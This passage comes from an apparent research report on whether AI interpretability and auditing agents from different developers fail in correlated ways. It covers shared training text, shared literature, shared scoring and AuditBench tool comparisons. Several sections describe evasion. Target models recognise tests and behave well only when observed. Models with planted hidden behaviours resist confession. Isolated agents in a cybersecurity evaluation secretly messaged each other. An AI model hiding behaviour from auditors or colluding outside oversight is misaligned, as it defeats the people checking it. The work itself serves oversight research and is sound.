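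Goel and colleagues compare this to affinity bias in job interviews, where interviewers prefer candidates like themselves. The same bias can arise simply because a judge without an answer key has to rely on its own answers, and therefore accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues describe this mechanism in their own test of judges on the two leaderboards. Their judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones, sometimes marking their correct answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and model against known answers.

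Shared mistakes between language models matter for interpreters because experimenters also use language models to score them. If the scoring model makes the same mistake as an interpreter about what a behaviour looks like, it may count a miss as a success. A panel of interpreters would then appear to fail together less often than it does.

### Forecasts and numerical estimates

Forecasts avoid the problem of tempting options because the answer is a number. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of yes on 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Spiro concludes that the three models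 function as "a single oracle with noise".

Part of this correlation comes from the outcomes themselves. If every well-informed person gives an event a 5% chance and it happens, they all have an error of −0.95, whatever else they have in common. The outcome enters both errors in every pair, so even forecasters who share nothing will have highly correlated errors. Suppose that half the questions resolve yes and that two forecasters answer each question with a random number between 0 and 1. Each error has a variance of 1/12 from the random number and 1/4 from the outcome. The 1/4 is common to both, so the correlation is

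(1/4) / (1/12 + 1/4) = 0.75.

Two random number generators would thus score as high as Gemini and GPT-4o.

The models were better than random, so a fairer benchmark is a pair of forecasters of similar quality who use separate evidence. The Brier score measures quality as the average squared error. It is 0 for perfect forecasts and 0.25 for someone who always answers 50%. If two forecasters have the same Brier score B, are well calibrated (events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time), and share nothing except that their evidence bears on the same outcome, the correlation between their errors is

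B / (q(1 − q)),

where q is the share of questions that resolve yes. The three models had an average Brier score of 0.175. This gives a correlation of 0.70 if half the questions resolved yes, and 0.77 if 35% did. The average among Spiro's three pairs was 0.77. The benchmark is rough, since all three models overestimated the chance of yes, but the observed correlation is close to what separate forecasters of this quality would produce.

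We therefore can't tell from the correlation whether the models are independent. Spiro also removed 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training, and the correlation rose slightly to 0.78. But the average Brier score on the remaining questions was 0.234, hardly better than always answering 50%, so the errors depended even more on the outcomes. A better test, which Spiro does not report, would compare the forecasts separately for questions that resolved yes and those that resolved no. Within each group the outcome is the same, so any correlation must come from the forecasts.

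The comparison with people has a similar problem. Spiro writes that human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, citing a 2014 paper by Mannes, Soll and Larrick, and concludes that the models' correlation is three to five times higher. But the human range comes from different questions. On the 568 questions, the Metaculus community's combined forecast had a Brier score of 0.084. By the formula above, even calibrated forecasters that accurate, with separate evidence, would have a correlation of at least 0.34. Most individuals are probably less accurate than the combined forecast, so their correlations would be higher. A like-for-like comparison would need individual forecasts on the same questions.

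Two newer studies look at numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. The errors of single estimates had a correlation of 0.59 when the estimates came from two different models and 0.91 when they came from the same model. When each model's errors were averaged on each question, the correlation between two models was 0.83. A few questions with enormous answers inflated that figure, and variants that limit their effect gave 0.64 to 0.67. Both errors are again measured against the same true answer, so they would be correlated if models all guessed too low on very large quantities. But the correlation was still 0.60 to 0.69 after removing the trend with the size of the answer.

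Averaging many such estimates achieves little. If n estimates have errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.59, thirty estimates are worth 1.65 independent ones. Models from the same family were not distinguishably more correlated than models from different families, which fits the small developer effect on Helm. A different model added more than another attempt by the same one, but a different family added no detectable further benefit.

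The other study, *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), includes 2026 models from two of the largest developers. The models guessed the coefficients of statistical regressions, such as one on diabetes data. Across only 34 coefficients, the errors of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 with those of two Gemini 3-series models from Google. The two Gemini models' errors had a correlation of 0.99 with each other. Part of the overlap arose because the models tended to describe how a factor relates to the outcome on its own, whereas a regression coefficient describes its effect with the other factors held fixed. Removing this shared mistake lowered the correlations on the real data sets, where the factors were related to one another, but not in a randomized test. The task is too narrow to support strong conclusions about interpreters, but the results show that models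 from two developers can still make nearly identical errors in 2026.

### Do stronger models fail more alike?

Goel and colleagues divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five bands by accuracy and calculated each model's average CAPA with models from other developers in the same band. Similarity rose with accuracy on both MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. This agrees with the results of Kim and colleagues, but the two studies are not entirely independent because both used the Hugging Face leaderboard.

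Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a significant factor in the trend. But their baseline treats all wrong options as equally likely, which could itself make stronger models' mistakes look more similar. Two weak models that cannot rule out any of three wrong options will choose the same one a third of the time when both are wrong. Two stronger models that can rule out the same two options will always choose the third when they are wrong. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, because accurate models would all choose the correct option and be marked as making the same error.

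On programming problems, by contrast, Pato Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed on different tests from other models more often than weak models did. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% of the gain expected if their failures were independent when voting in groups of three, and 69% in groups of five, compared with averages of 43% and 44%.

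The results may differ partly because Goel and colleagues compared strong models with other strong models, while the coding study compared each strong model with all the others, many of them weak. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression gives a match rate of 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation above average, but 58% when one of them is instead one standard deviation below. A strong model's mistakes can therefore resemble those of other strong models more than those of most models.

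The coding study's Z score also tends to be lower when one program fails more tests than the other. Suppose a weak program fails five of ten tests and a strong one fails only one test, which is among those five. The strong program never fails where the weak one succeeds, but Z is only 1.0. If two weak programs fail the same five tests, Z is 3.0. A low score between a strong model and a weak one therefore does not mean that the weak model can catch the strong one's mistakes.

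Weak models also fail differently on these tasks. On a multiple-choice question, a weak model that doesn't know the answer may pick almost any option, which spreads its errors. On programming problems, weak models often made the same simple mistake. Of 254 programs that ran out of time because they used a slow method, 209 came from four models, and none came from the strongest. Stronger models avoided such mistakes, so their remaining failures were more distinctive. They were also consistent, since the failures of GPT-OSS programs overlapped much more with one another than with those of other models' programs, especially on edge cases.

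The studies also covered different models. The Kim and Goel studies covered hundreds, all from early 2025 or before. The coding study included newer ones, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5, but too few strong models to show whether the strongest systems from different developers are converging.

A false accusation against a sound model, like a program bug, can take many forms, so two interpreters may well make different ones. But a miss has only one form, so what matters is how often two interpreters miss the same target. The Helm estimates suggest that the correlation between failures rises with accuracy, from 0.36 for weak pairs to 0.54 for strong ones. Even so, both models were wrong on 9% of questions in the strong pairs and 25% in the weak pairs. In Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation, firms that used the latest model from each of five developers hired better applicants than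 firms that used randomly chosen models, although the latest models were more alike. Two accurate models with overlapping mistakes can therefore be a better choice than two weaker ones with more varied mistakes.

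## What could make several AI interpreters wrong in the same way?

Models from different developers make correlated errors, but the correlations alone don't explain why. The cause matters to anyone assembling a panel of interpreters, because buying them from three companies protects against a weakness specific to one company, but not against one that comes from text all three trained on or from a question the buyer puts to all three. At least six shared causes could affect interpreters, and the evidence for them ranges from direct experiments to analogies with software.

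### The same training text

When the evidence about a target fits several explanations, an interpreter has to choose one, and the choice depends partly on what its training led it to expect. In an example run from *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 examined an attention head that earlier researchers had described as copying the recipient's name in sentences about giving. The agent concluded that the head identifies human recipients in social interactions. It reported that the head responded differently to companies and celestial bodies, which is some evidence for this reading. It then added that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense" because human interactions are reciprocal, but no experiment supported this explanation. Such explanations are common in human writing, so another model trained on the same writing could easily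 give the same one.

The overlap in training text is easiest to measure for public corpora. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) compared large web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi, most of which different research groups had compiled separately. Removing near-duplicates cut the Arabic text by 41%, from 301 billion tokens to 178 billion, the Turkish by 45% and the Hindi by 42%. These figures count every extra copy, including some within a single corpus. Of the distinct text that remained, about 30% in Arabic, 33% in Turkish and 36% in Hindi came from documents found in at least two corpora.

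Alrashed and Orabona treat such agreement as a sign of quality. They count each corpus that keeps a document as an "independent vote" for it, and a model trained only on Arabic documents with two or more votes scored slightly higher (0.161) than one trained on the best single corpus (0.154). But the compilers had mostly filtered the same pool of web pages, so their votes have a common cause too. If several developers selected text in this way, each would favor documents that the others had kept. Their models might each improve but become less useful as checks on one another.

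The companies whose models run most interpreters disclose much less. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group in Ireland, reports that none of the summaries mentioned the data sources at issue in current lawsuits over AI training. Meta, OpenAI and xAI all say they use public, licensed, user and synthetic data, among other kinds. They therefore draw on the same kinds of sources, but we can't tell from this whether they use the same documents.

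We can also look for shared causes by studying the models' mistakes. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), a study of how language models map the world's writing, measured how often models from four families wrongly attributed or denied each of a set of features, and compared those error rates with what guessing from each feature's frequency would produce. The pattern of deviations was nearly the same in every family, with correlations between 0.903 and 0.976. The researchers argue that the four differ in essentially every respect except that they learned from the same web. However, the models were also tested on the same features against the same reference answers, so a vaguely defined feature would push all of them in the same direction, whatever their training data.

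*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) has a more useful comparison because one of its models differed in kind. The study measured the overlap between two models' errors as the number of documents both misclassified, divided by the number at least one misclassified. The errors of text-generating models, like those behind chatbots, overlapped far more than they would if they were independent. The errors of RoBERTa, an older type of model, overlapped less with theirs, at 0.24 and 0.27 in two tasks. The researchers suggest that the text-generating models make similar errors because they come from similar data and procedures, whereas RoBERTa relies less on prior expectations and more on its training data for the task.

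Even an overlap of 0.24 may be well above what independent errors would produce. If two models were each wrong on 20% of documents, independent errors would overlap by 0.11. An overlap of 0.24 would mean that both were wrong on 7.7% of documents, instead of the 4% expected from independent errors. RoBERTa also differs from the other models in several ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to training text.

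Developers can also make models alike without training them on the same documents. A model trained on another model's outputs may learn its mistakes along with its skills. This is one possible reason why Text Unicorn and Palmyra X V3 make nearly identical mistakes. Post-training, in which developers adjust a model using human ratings of its answers, could also make models alike if raters at different companies reward the same habits. Spiro lists overlapping data, similar post-training and the common transformer design as possible reasons for correlated forecasting errors, but does not test them.

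Some researchers suspect that large networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, whatever their developers do. Barez and colleagues discuss this idea, called the Platonic representation hypothesis, among the core hypotheses of their field. If the interpreters on a panel converge because they are all becoming accurate, they have fewer errors to share, but they could still converge on the same remaining errors.

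There is strong evidence that AI models' training texts overlap and that their mistakes do too. The shared text plausibly causes many of the shared mistakes, but this is untested. A direct test would train models on separate bodies of text and compare their errors.

### The same published findings

Interpreters may also know in advance what researchers have found in a particular network. *Pitfalls* examined this risk with six circuits from earlier papers. A circuit is the group of components in a model that together perform a task, and researchers had already sorted each circuit's components by function. Two of the circuits, in different models, complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The other four choose an end year later than a war's start year, finish an acronym, name the colour of an object, and say which object is in a particular box.

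The agent received the list of components and twenty example prompts, and had to explain what each component does. It could see which next word a component's output would predict and which words a head attended to, and it could replace a component's output on one prompt with its output on another. It used 14.2 tool calls per component on average. Claude then grouped the components by function, and GPT-5 matched the explanations with the published ones. The agent's results looked competitive with the human analyses, but so did those of a simpler system in which the same model read a fixed set of experimental results and answered in one pass.

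The researchers then asked Claude what it knew about the circuit for the Mary and John task, without letting it run any experiments. Claude listed the components by layer and number, along with their functions. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of recalling the circuit. For the task about boxes, Claude did not recall the paper but guessed an algorithm similar to the published one. There are few well-studied circuits and only a few plausible explanations for each, so a model with general knowledge of the field can get much of the answer right by guessing.

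Reading the agent's reports would not have exposed this. Claude never stated during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms. Its answers were also imperfect, which might have led a reader to think it was working them out. If an Anthropic interpreter and an OpenAI interpreter agree on this circuit because both are repeating the paper, their agreement adds no new evidence, and any mistake in the paper would appear in both reports.

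To find out how much the agent relied on memory, the researchers mixed its experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. An agent that only recited the paper would do equally well with any mixture. On the Mary and John task, accuracy barely changed until shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, and then it fell substantially. The fall is evidence that the agent used its experimental results. It is also mild evidence against the idea that an interpreter falls back on the literature when the data are useless, since the right answers were still in its memory. The earlier stability is harder to interpret, because the agent may have filled the gaps from memory or seen the original pattern through the noise.

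The agent's experiments also led it to question the published label of the "previous-token" head. An interpreter that knows the published work can therefore still correct it. This is a reason to worry less about memorisation, but the test covers only one model on one famous circuit.

Interpreters cannot recall a published analysis of a newly trained target, but the literature could still lead them to look for familiar mechanisms. Recall is a more direct problem for benchmarks of planted behaviours. Once researchers publish the list of behaviours, later models may learn it in training. Interpreters built on those models could then do well on the benchmark and still miss the same unfamiliar behaviours.

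### A check that does not use the literature

*Pitfalls* proposes a test that needs neither the published explanations nor a language model as judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging them should make little difference to the model. Each head has one set of weights that determines which words it attends to and another that determines what information it passes on. The researchers exchanged each set between two heads and measured how much the model's predictions for the next word changed, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if the predictions stay the same. The distance between the two heads is the average over the two exchanges:

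d(h₁, h₂) = ½ (√JSD_attend + √JSD_pass).

A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. For each head, let a be its average distance to the rest of its group and b its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which ranges from −1 to 1. A head at an average distance of 0.1 from its own group and 0.2 from the nearest other group scores 0.5. If the distances are the other way round, it scores −0.5.

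| Task | Target model | Parts of the circuit | Published groups | Random grouping | Published grouping | Agent's grouping, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Later year | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 other layers | 2 | no score | no score | no score |
| Acronyms | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
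| Coloured objects | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Objects in boxes | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 |

The task about years has no score, probably because all its heads belong to one group and the test needs at least two. On the other five tasks, both the published groupings and the agent's scored better than random ones. In four of the five, the agent's groupings tended to score higher the more closely they matched the published ones. The agent's best attempt at the acronym task scored 0.30, compared with 0.16 for the published human grouping, so a grouping can score higher than the one in the literature.

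This test is valuable for a panel because an interpreter that repeats the literature does well on it only if the literature is right. But it checks how an interpreter groups heads, not how it describes them, so two interpreters could group the heads correctly and both be wrong about what the groups do. The researchers call the method a proof of concept.

### The same question

The instructions that tell interpreters what to look for play the same role as the common specification in N-version programming. A regulator might ask five interpreters whether a target has a hidden goal. Suppose the target instead writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in a request. If the interpreters treat this as a trained reflex rather than a goal, all five may correctly report that they found no hidden goal, without mentioning the insecure code.

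The instructions in *Pitfalls* show how much a shared question can contain. Before each of more than 400 analyses, the agent received the component to study, a description of its tools, guidance on how to interpret their results, and some initial results. The list of components came from the earlier papers. If a paper had left out a component, neither the agent nor a different model with the same instructions would have examined it.

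The agent's instructions also required a single hypothesis that explains the component's role in most of the prompts. Yet the researchers conclude elsewhere in the paper that a single explanation can be misleading if a component shows a pattern in only some cases. An interpreter that follows the instructions will tend to report one function for a component that has two, whichever model it runs on.

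The guidance on interpreting results appears to contain a small error. The agent learns to replace the model's activation for "Italy" with one for "Austria" in a prompt about the capitals of France and Italy, and see which capital becomes more likely. According to the instructions, the component stores position if the original country's capital becomes more likely, and identity if the new country's does. The original country is Italy, so the first answer should be Rome, but the worked example gives Paris. There is no evidence that this misled the agent, but it received the same sentence in every analysis, so rerunning it would not have revealed any misreading the sentence caused.

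The best evidence about shared questions comes from software, where ambiguities in a specification caused shared faults among human programmers and, later, among coding agents. No published experiment seems to have varied the question given to a panel of interpreters while keeping everything else fixed. The coding results suggest that rewording the question alone would change little. Asking about different things, such as goals, triggers and concealed knowledge, might do more. A panel can't avoid shared questions entirely, because its members' reports can be compared only if they cover something in common.

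### The same scoring

Developers improve interpreters by scoring them and keeping what scores well. If they all use a score that rewards the wrong thing, their interpreters can develop the same weakness even if the developers work independently.

Much automated interpretability relies on a score for explanations of features. Two studies have tested this score on cases where a meaningful explanation should be impossible or at least harder to find. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time. One language model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes an explanation. A language model then reads the explanation and new passages with certain words marked, and judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. The more accurate its judgments, the higher the explanation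 scores.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to networks that had learned nothing. They replaced the trained weights of the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters, with random numbers of similar size. They also used the models as they were before training. They sampled 100 features from each layer of each network, and Llama-3.1-70B wrote and scored the explanations.

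In the largest model, the trained and randomised networks had overlapping scores. As a control, the researchers ran the trained network on input in which each word got a new random code every time it appeared, and this scored close to chance. The procedure can therefore give low scores, but it does not reliably give them to randomised networks. In small models, randomised networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew, so a check on a small model might have missed the problem.

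The high scores may be accurate. Many features of the random networks responded to only one word or a few, and "active on this word" can be an accurate explanation of such a feature. A random network still passes on information about which words are in its input. The mistake is to take a high average score as evidence that the explanations describe something the network learned. Heap and colleagues found that a different measure did separate trained networks from random ones. Features in later layers tended to respond to a wider variety of words in trained networks, but to only a few in random ones.

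Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized parts of the tool instead of the model being interpreted. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, along with versions in which they fixed important parts at random values or kept them close to random. The versions with random parts had an explanation score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. The scores were also close on tests of matching single features to known concepts (0.69 and 0.72) and making precise edits to the model's knowledge (0.73 and 0.72).

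They also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to count how many an autoencoder recovered. In the more realistic of two settings, all four autoencoder designs accounted for 71% of the variation in the activations. But three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of which were among the most frequent, while the fourth recovered 43%.

Together these results are good evidence that an explanation tool can do well on common scores even when it has found little. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models with one explainer, and they do not claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing in trained networks. Neither study examined complete interpreters, so we don't know how often this weakness leads an interpreter to report something wrong about its target. Still, if several groups use the same score to choose their tools, they could all keep a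 tool that misses rare features, which is where a seldom-used hidden behaviour might appear.

The judge can also be a common cause of error, beyond the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found. In *Pitfalls*, the agent's explanations could name the component they described, and the judge seemed to have learned the published circuit. Such a judge could recognise the component and match a vague explanation to the right answer. The agent and the judge came from different companies, but both had learned from the same literature, so the difference may not have been a safeguard.

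### A target that recognises the test

Shared errors can come from the target as well as from the interpreters and the people who build and score them. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the radar echoes did not depend on which program was reading them, but a language model receives the interpreter's messages as input and can respond to signs that it is being tested. If it behaves well whenever it sees such signs, every interpreter that relies on its behaviour gets the same false impression.

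Barez and colleagues write that standard safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to have the intended aims during training or testing but actually has others. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have also reported that advanced models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and some models' written reasoning mentions this. These reports do not measure how often several interpreters miss the same problem because a model has recognised a test.

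The effect on a panel could be large. Suppose that 1,000 targets each have a problem, and 50 of them recognise every test conversation and behave well in it. Two behavioural interpreters both miss these 50, and each independently misses 50 of the remaining 950, so each misses 10% in total. About 53 targets, or 5.3%, are then missed by both, compared with 1% if all their misses were independent. A panel of ten such interpreters would still miss the 50 targets that recognise the tests.

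How consistently a target recognises tests matters as much as how often. Suppose a target has a 90% chance of recognising each test conversation, independently of the others. An interpreter that holds twenty conversations then has an 88% chance of at least one that the target mistakes for real use. The interpreter must still provoke the behaviour in that conversation and notice it, but holding more conversations can help. More conversations do not help if the target recognises something common to all of them, such as the style in which language models write test scenarios. Interpreters from different developers may share that style, in which case adding a second interpreter would be little better than having the first make more attempts.

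In Eckhardt and Lee's examples, an input's difficulty is unrelated to how much a failure on it matters. But when a target conceals its behaviour, the problem that interpreters are looking for is also what makes the target hard to examine. The miss rate on planted behaviours may therefore be a poor guide to the miss rate on the targets that would do the most harm. AuditBench partly addresses this by training its targets not to admit their behaviours, but a target that denies a habit when asked is easier to catch than one that drops the habit during tests.

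An interpreter that reads the target's activations may avoid being misled by its behaviour, though it may have other blind spots. For interpreters that rely on conversation, the target recognising that it is being tested is probably the most worrying common cause of error, and it is also among the least measured. Adding more of these interpreters may not reduce the problem at all.

### Contact between interpreters

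Interpreters run in separate sandboxes may still communicate, although sandboxing seems a stronger guarantee than telling students not to talk to one another. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation from July 2026 in which the agents were meant to be isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that roughly 1,200 of the agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

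This case shows that an operator's intention to isolate agents is not evidence that they were isolated. These agents were not interpreters, however, and the case does not show that interpreters would seek one another out.

A small amount of contact is enough to undermine a panel. Suppose that each interpreter misses a fraction p of problems, and that the second adopts the first one's conclusion with probability c and otherwise reaches its own independently. Both then miss with probability

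p(c + (1 − c)p) = p² + cp(1 − p).

This is the earlier formula for joint misses with c in place of the correlation. If each interpreter misses 10% of problems and the second copies the first 20% of the time, both miss the same problem in 2.8% of cases, almost three times the 1% expected if they were independent.

Interpreters can share information without sending messages. A second interpreter might find the first one's notes in a shared folder, or read an earlier audit in the target's documentation. Sharing can be useful, and pooling the findings of many runs helped Anthropic's auditing agent. But if interpreters exchange findings before they write their reports, agreement between the reports is no longer evidence from separate investigations. To count the reports separately, an operator has to check the logs for messages, shared files and earlier reports.

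## Do different methods add more independence than different models?

If interpreters make the same mistakes because their language models learned from the same text, one remedy is to have them examine the target in different ways. An interpreter that questions the target and one that searches the target's training data may fail for different reasons, even if they run on the same model. Littlewood and Miller's result on mixed pairs is a reason to expect some benefit, but the size of the benefit depends on what the two methods share between examining the target and writing the final report.

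### What each method needs

Interpreters can draw on at least six methods.

Behavioural search means sending the target many prompts and looking for odd replies. Anthropic's open-source tool Petri automates this by having one language model hold long conversations with the target and another score the transcripts. The search fails if no prompt brings out the behaviour.

Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to recognise a labelled property, such as sentence length, from a model's activations. They need labelled examples, so they can only find a problem that someone has already thought of. Barez and colleagues also urge care in interpreting a probe's success, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

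A sparse autoencoder gives an interpreter a dictionary, the list of features that the autoencoder learned. The interpreter depends on this list and on the explanation of each feature.

Interventions change the target's activations while it runs and show how its output changes. The interpreter might copy in activations from another prompt, as in the test with Italy and Austria, or push the target's own activations in a chosen direction, which researchers call steering. The result depends on which change the interpreter makes.

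Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations in plain words. Their answers can be too general to be useful.

Training-data search looks through the documents the target was trained on. It needs the developer's cooperation, and it shows what the target could have learned, which may differ from what it did learn.

The table lists what each pair of methods shares when one team applies all six to the same target with the same prompts.

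| | Probes | Autoencoders | Interventions | Activation oracles | Training-data search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural search | prompts | prompts | prompts, replies | prompts | nothing |
| Probes | | prompts, activations | prompts, activations | prompts, activations | nothing |
| Autoencoders | | | prompts, activations, sometimes the dictionary | prompts, activations | nothing |
| Interventions | | | | prompts, activations | nothing |
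| Activation oracles | | | | | nothing |

An intervention that steers the target model along one of the autoencoder's features relies on the autoencoder's dictionary. If one agent reads the results of two methods and writes the report, the methods also share that agent's language model.

Separate organisations can also share these inputs. AuditBench used a ready-made autoencoder from the company Goodfire, and any other team that used it would get the same features and explanations. Anthropic assessed its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 with automated auditing of the kind Petri performs, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, used a pre-release version of Petri in its own tests of that model. If Petri has a blind spot, the institute's independence from the developer would not have removed it.

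Training-data search shares the least with the other methods, but it can also miss problems. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built nine target models that answer harmful requests written in a cipher. The training documents were either harmless or encrypted, so someone who read them might have found nothing wrong. The paper's own method makes a small addition to a target's weights that leads it to describe what it has learned. The method exposed the targets' willingness to comply in 57.8% of attempts, and at least once for seven of the nine.

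Using the same prompts can matter as much as reading the same activations. In AuditBench, the autoencoder, the activation oracle and a third white-box tool all read the target's activations on the same 50 generic prompts. A behaviour that appears only when the user claims to work at Anthropic may not show up on such prompts. This could be why none of the white-box tools helped the agent find the praise reserved for Anthropic's researchers.

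### Thirteen sets of tools on AuditBench

AuditBench provides the best evidence on how much the method matters. Sheshadri and colleagues investigated each of the 56 targets 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. Every set included ordinary chat, and 12 added one more tool.

The three most successful tools change how the agent gets text from the target. Prefilling makes the target begin its reply with words the agent chooses. User sampling makes it write the user's messages. Text completion makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. Each tool has a plain version, where the agent writes every input itself, and a scaffolded version, where a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at once.

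| Tool added to ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, plain | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Black-box access alone does not explain why black-box tools did best, since the plain versions did no better than chat. Agents often did not use the plain versions, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion they never called it. The helper model solved this problem by supplying many varied inputs. The agent could also give the helper a hint about what to look for, while the tools that read activations always returned results for the same fixed prompts.

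The targets' training also helped scaffolded text completion. Half of the targets learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the other half from sample conversations showing it. Scaffolded text completion found the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which leaves an average of about 31% for the targets trained on conversations. A model that learned its behaviour from documents may well reveal it when asked to continue a document, but a real problem might not come from training on documents.

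White-box tools helped only on the easiest group of targets, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On targets given the stronger of two kinds of training against confession, the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the raw output of these tools was too long and noisy for the agent to use directly. Steering towards honesty led targets to admit to problems they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

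Shenoy and colleagues gave the same agent their adapter and report a success rate of 59%, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. The adapter's lead may be smaller, because Sheshadri and colleagues later found an error in the training data of some targets. After they retrained those targets and reran their experiments, their figure for scaffolded text completion was 58.0%.

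### Do the tools miss the same targets?

Sheshadri and colleagues chart each tool's success rate on each of 56 targets. If separate runs on a target are independent, multiplying two tools' miss rates on each target and averaging the products would estimate how often both tools miss. The researchers did not publish this calculation, and it could not show whether changing the tool adds more independence than changing the model's developer, because the agent always ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

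Success counts are available for two targets, both trained on documents. On the target with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the autoencoder, 14 with the activation oracle and 15 with scaffolded text completion. On the target that praises Anthropic's researchers, it rarely succeeded with chat or white-box tools but succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with scaffolded user sampling.

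Two interpreters cannot both miss a target more often than the better one misses it. A pair with the activation oracle and scaffolded user sampling would both miss the first target at most 12.5% of the time and the second at most 6.25%, an average of at most 9.4%. Two interpreters with different white-box tools would nearly always both miss the second target, so their average joint miss rate would be close to 50% or higher. Mixing white-box and black-box methods clearly helps here. But Sheshadri and colleagues chose these targets to illustrate cases where a tool mattered, and the first was one of the 12 they had used to tune the tools.

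On the hardest group of targets, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none beat it by more than 2.1 points. The tools might still have found different behaviours, as the agent with Petri's summaries did, but the averages suggest that some targets are hard for most methods.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) supports this suspicion. (A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw to study it.) In a set of clinical targets with planted biases, an auditing agent that used only black-box tools did better on the targets that put their bias into words more often (correlation 0.79). The properties that predicted success with black-box tools predicted success with white-box tools in a similar way. In terms of the difficulty function, a target that is hard for one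 method tends to be hard for the other, which makes the covariance positive.

Some joint misses may reflect weak targets. If a target hardly has its intended behaviour, every method will miss it, and an experimenter will count a coincident failure that reveals little about the methods. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench targets based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a target had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts designed to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. The AuditBench results above come from a larger base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and in Sheshadri and colleagues' own tests all 56 of those targets showed their behaviours more strongly than the original model.

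### One agent reading several tools

A good tool does not guarantee a good report, because the agent can misinterpret the evidence the tool provides. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One target cheats on programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Another target becomes more and more enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for flattery.

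A simple model shows what this means for a panel. Suppose that a tool turns up clear evidence on a fraction t of targets, and that the reader understands such evidence on a fraction r of targets, independently of the tool. One interpreter then succeeds with probability rt. Suppose also that a shared reader fails on the same targets whichever tool it uses, and that a shared tool fails on the same targets whoever reads it. The probability that at least one of two interpreters succeeds is

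- rt(2 − t) if they have different tools and the same reader,
- rt(2 − r) if they have the same tool and different readers,
- rt(2 − rt) if both differ.

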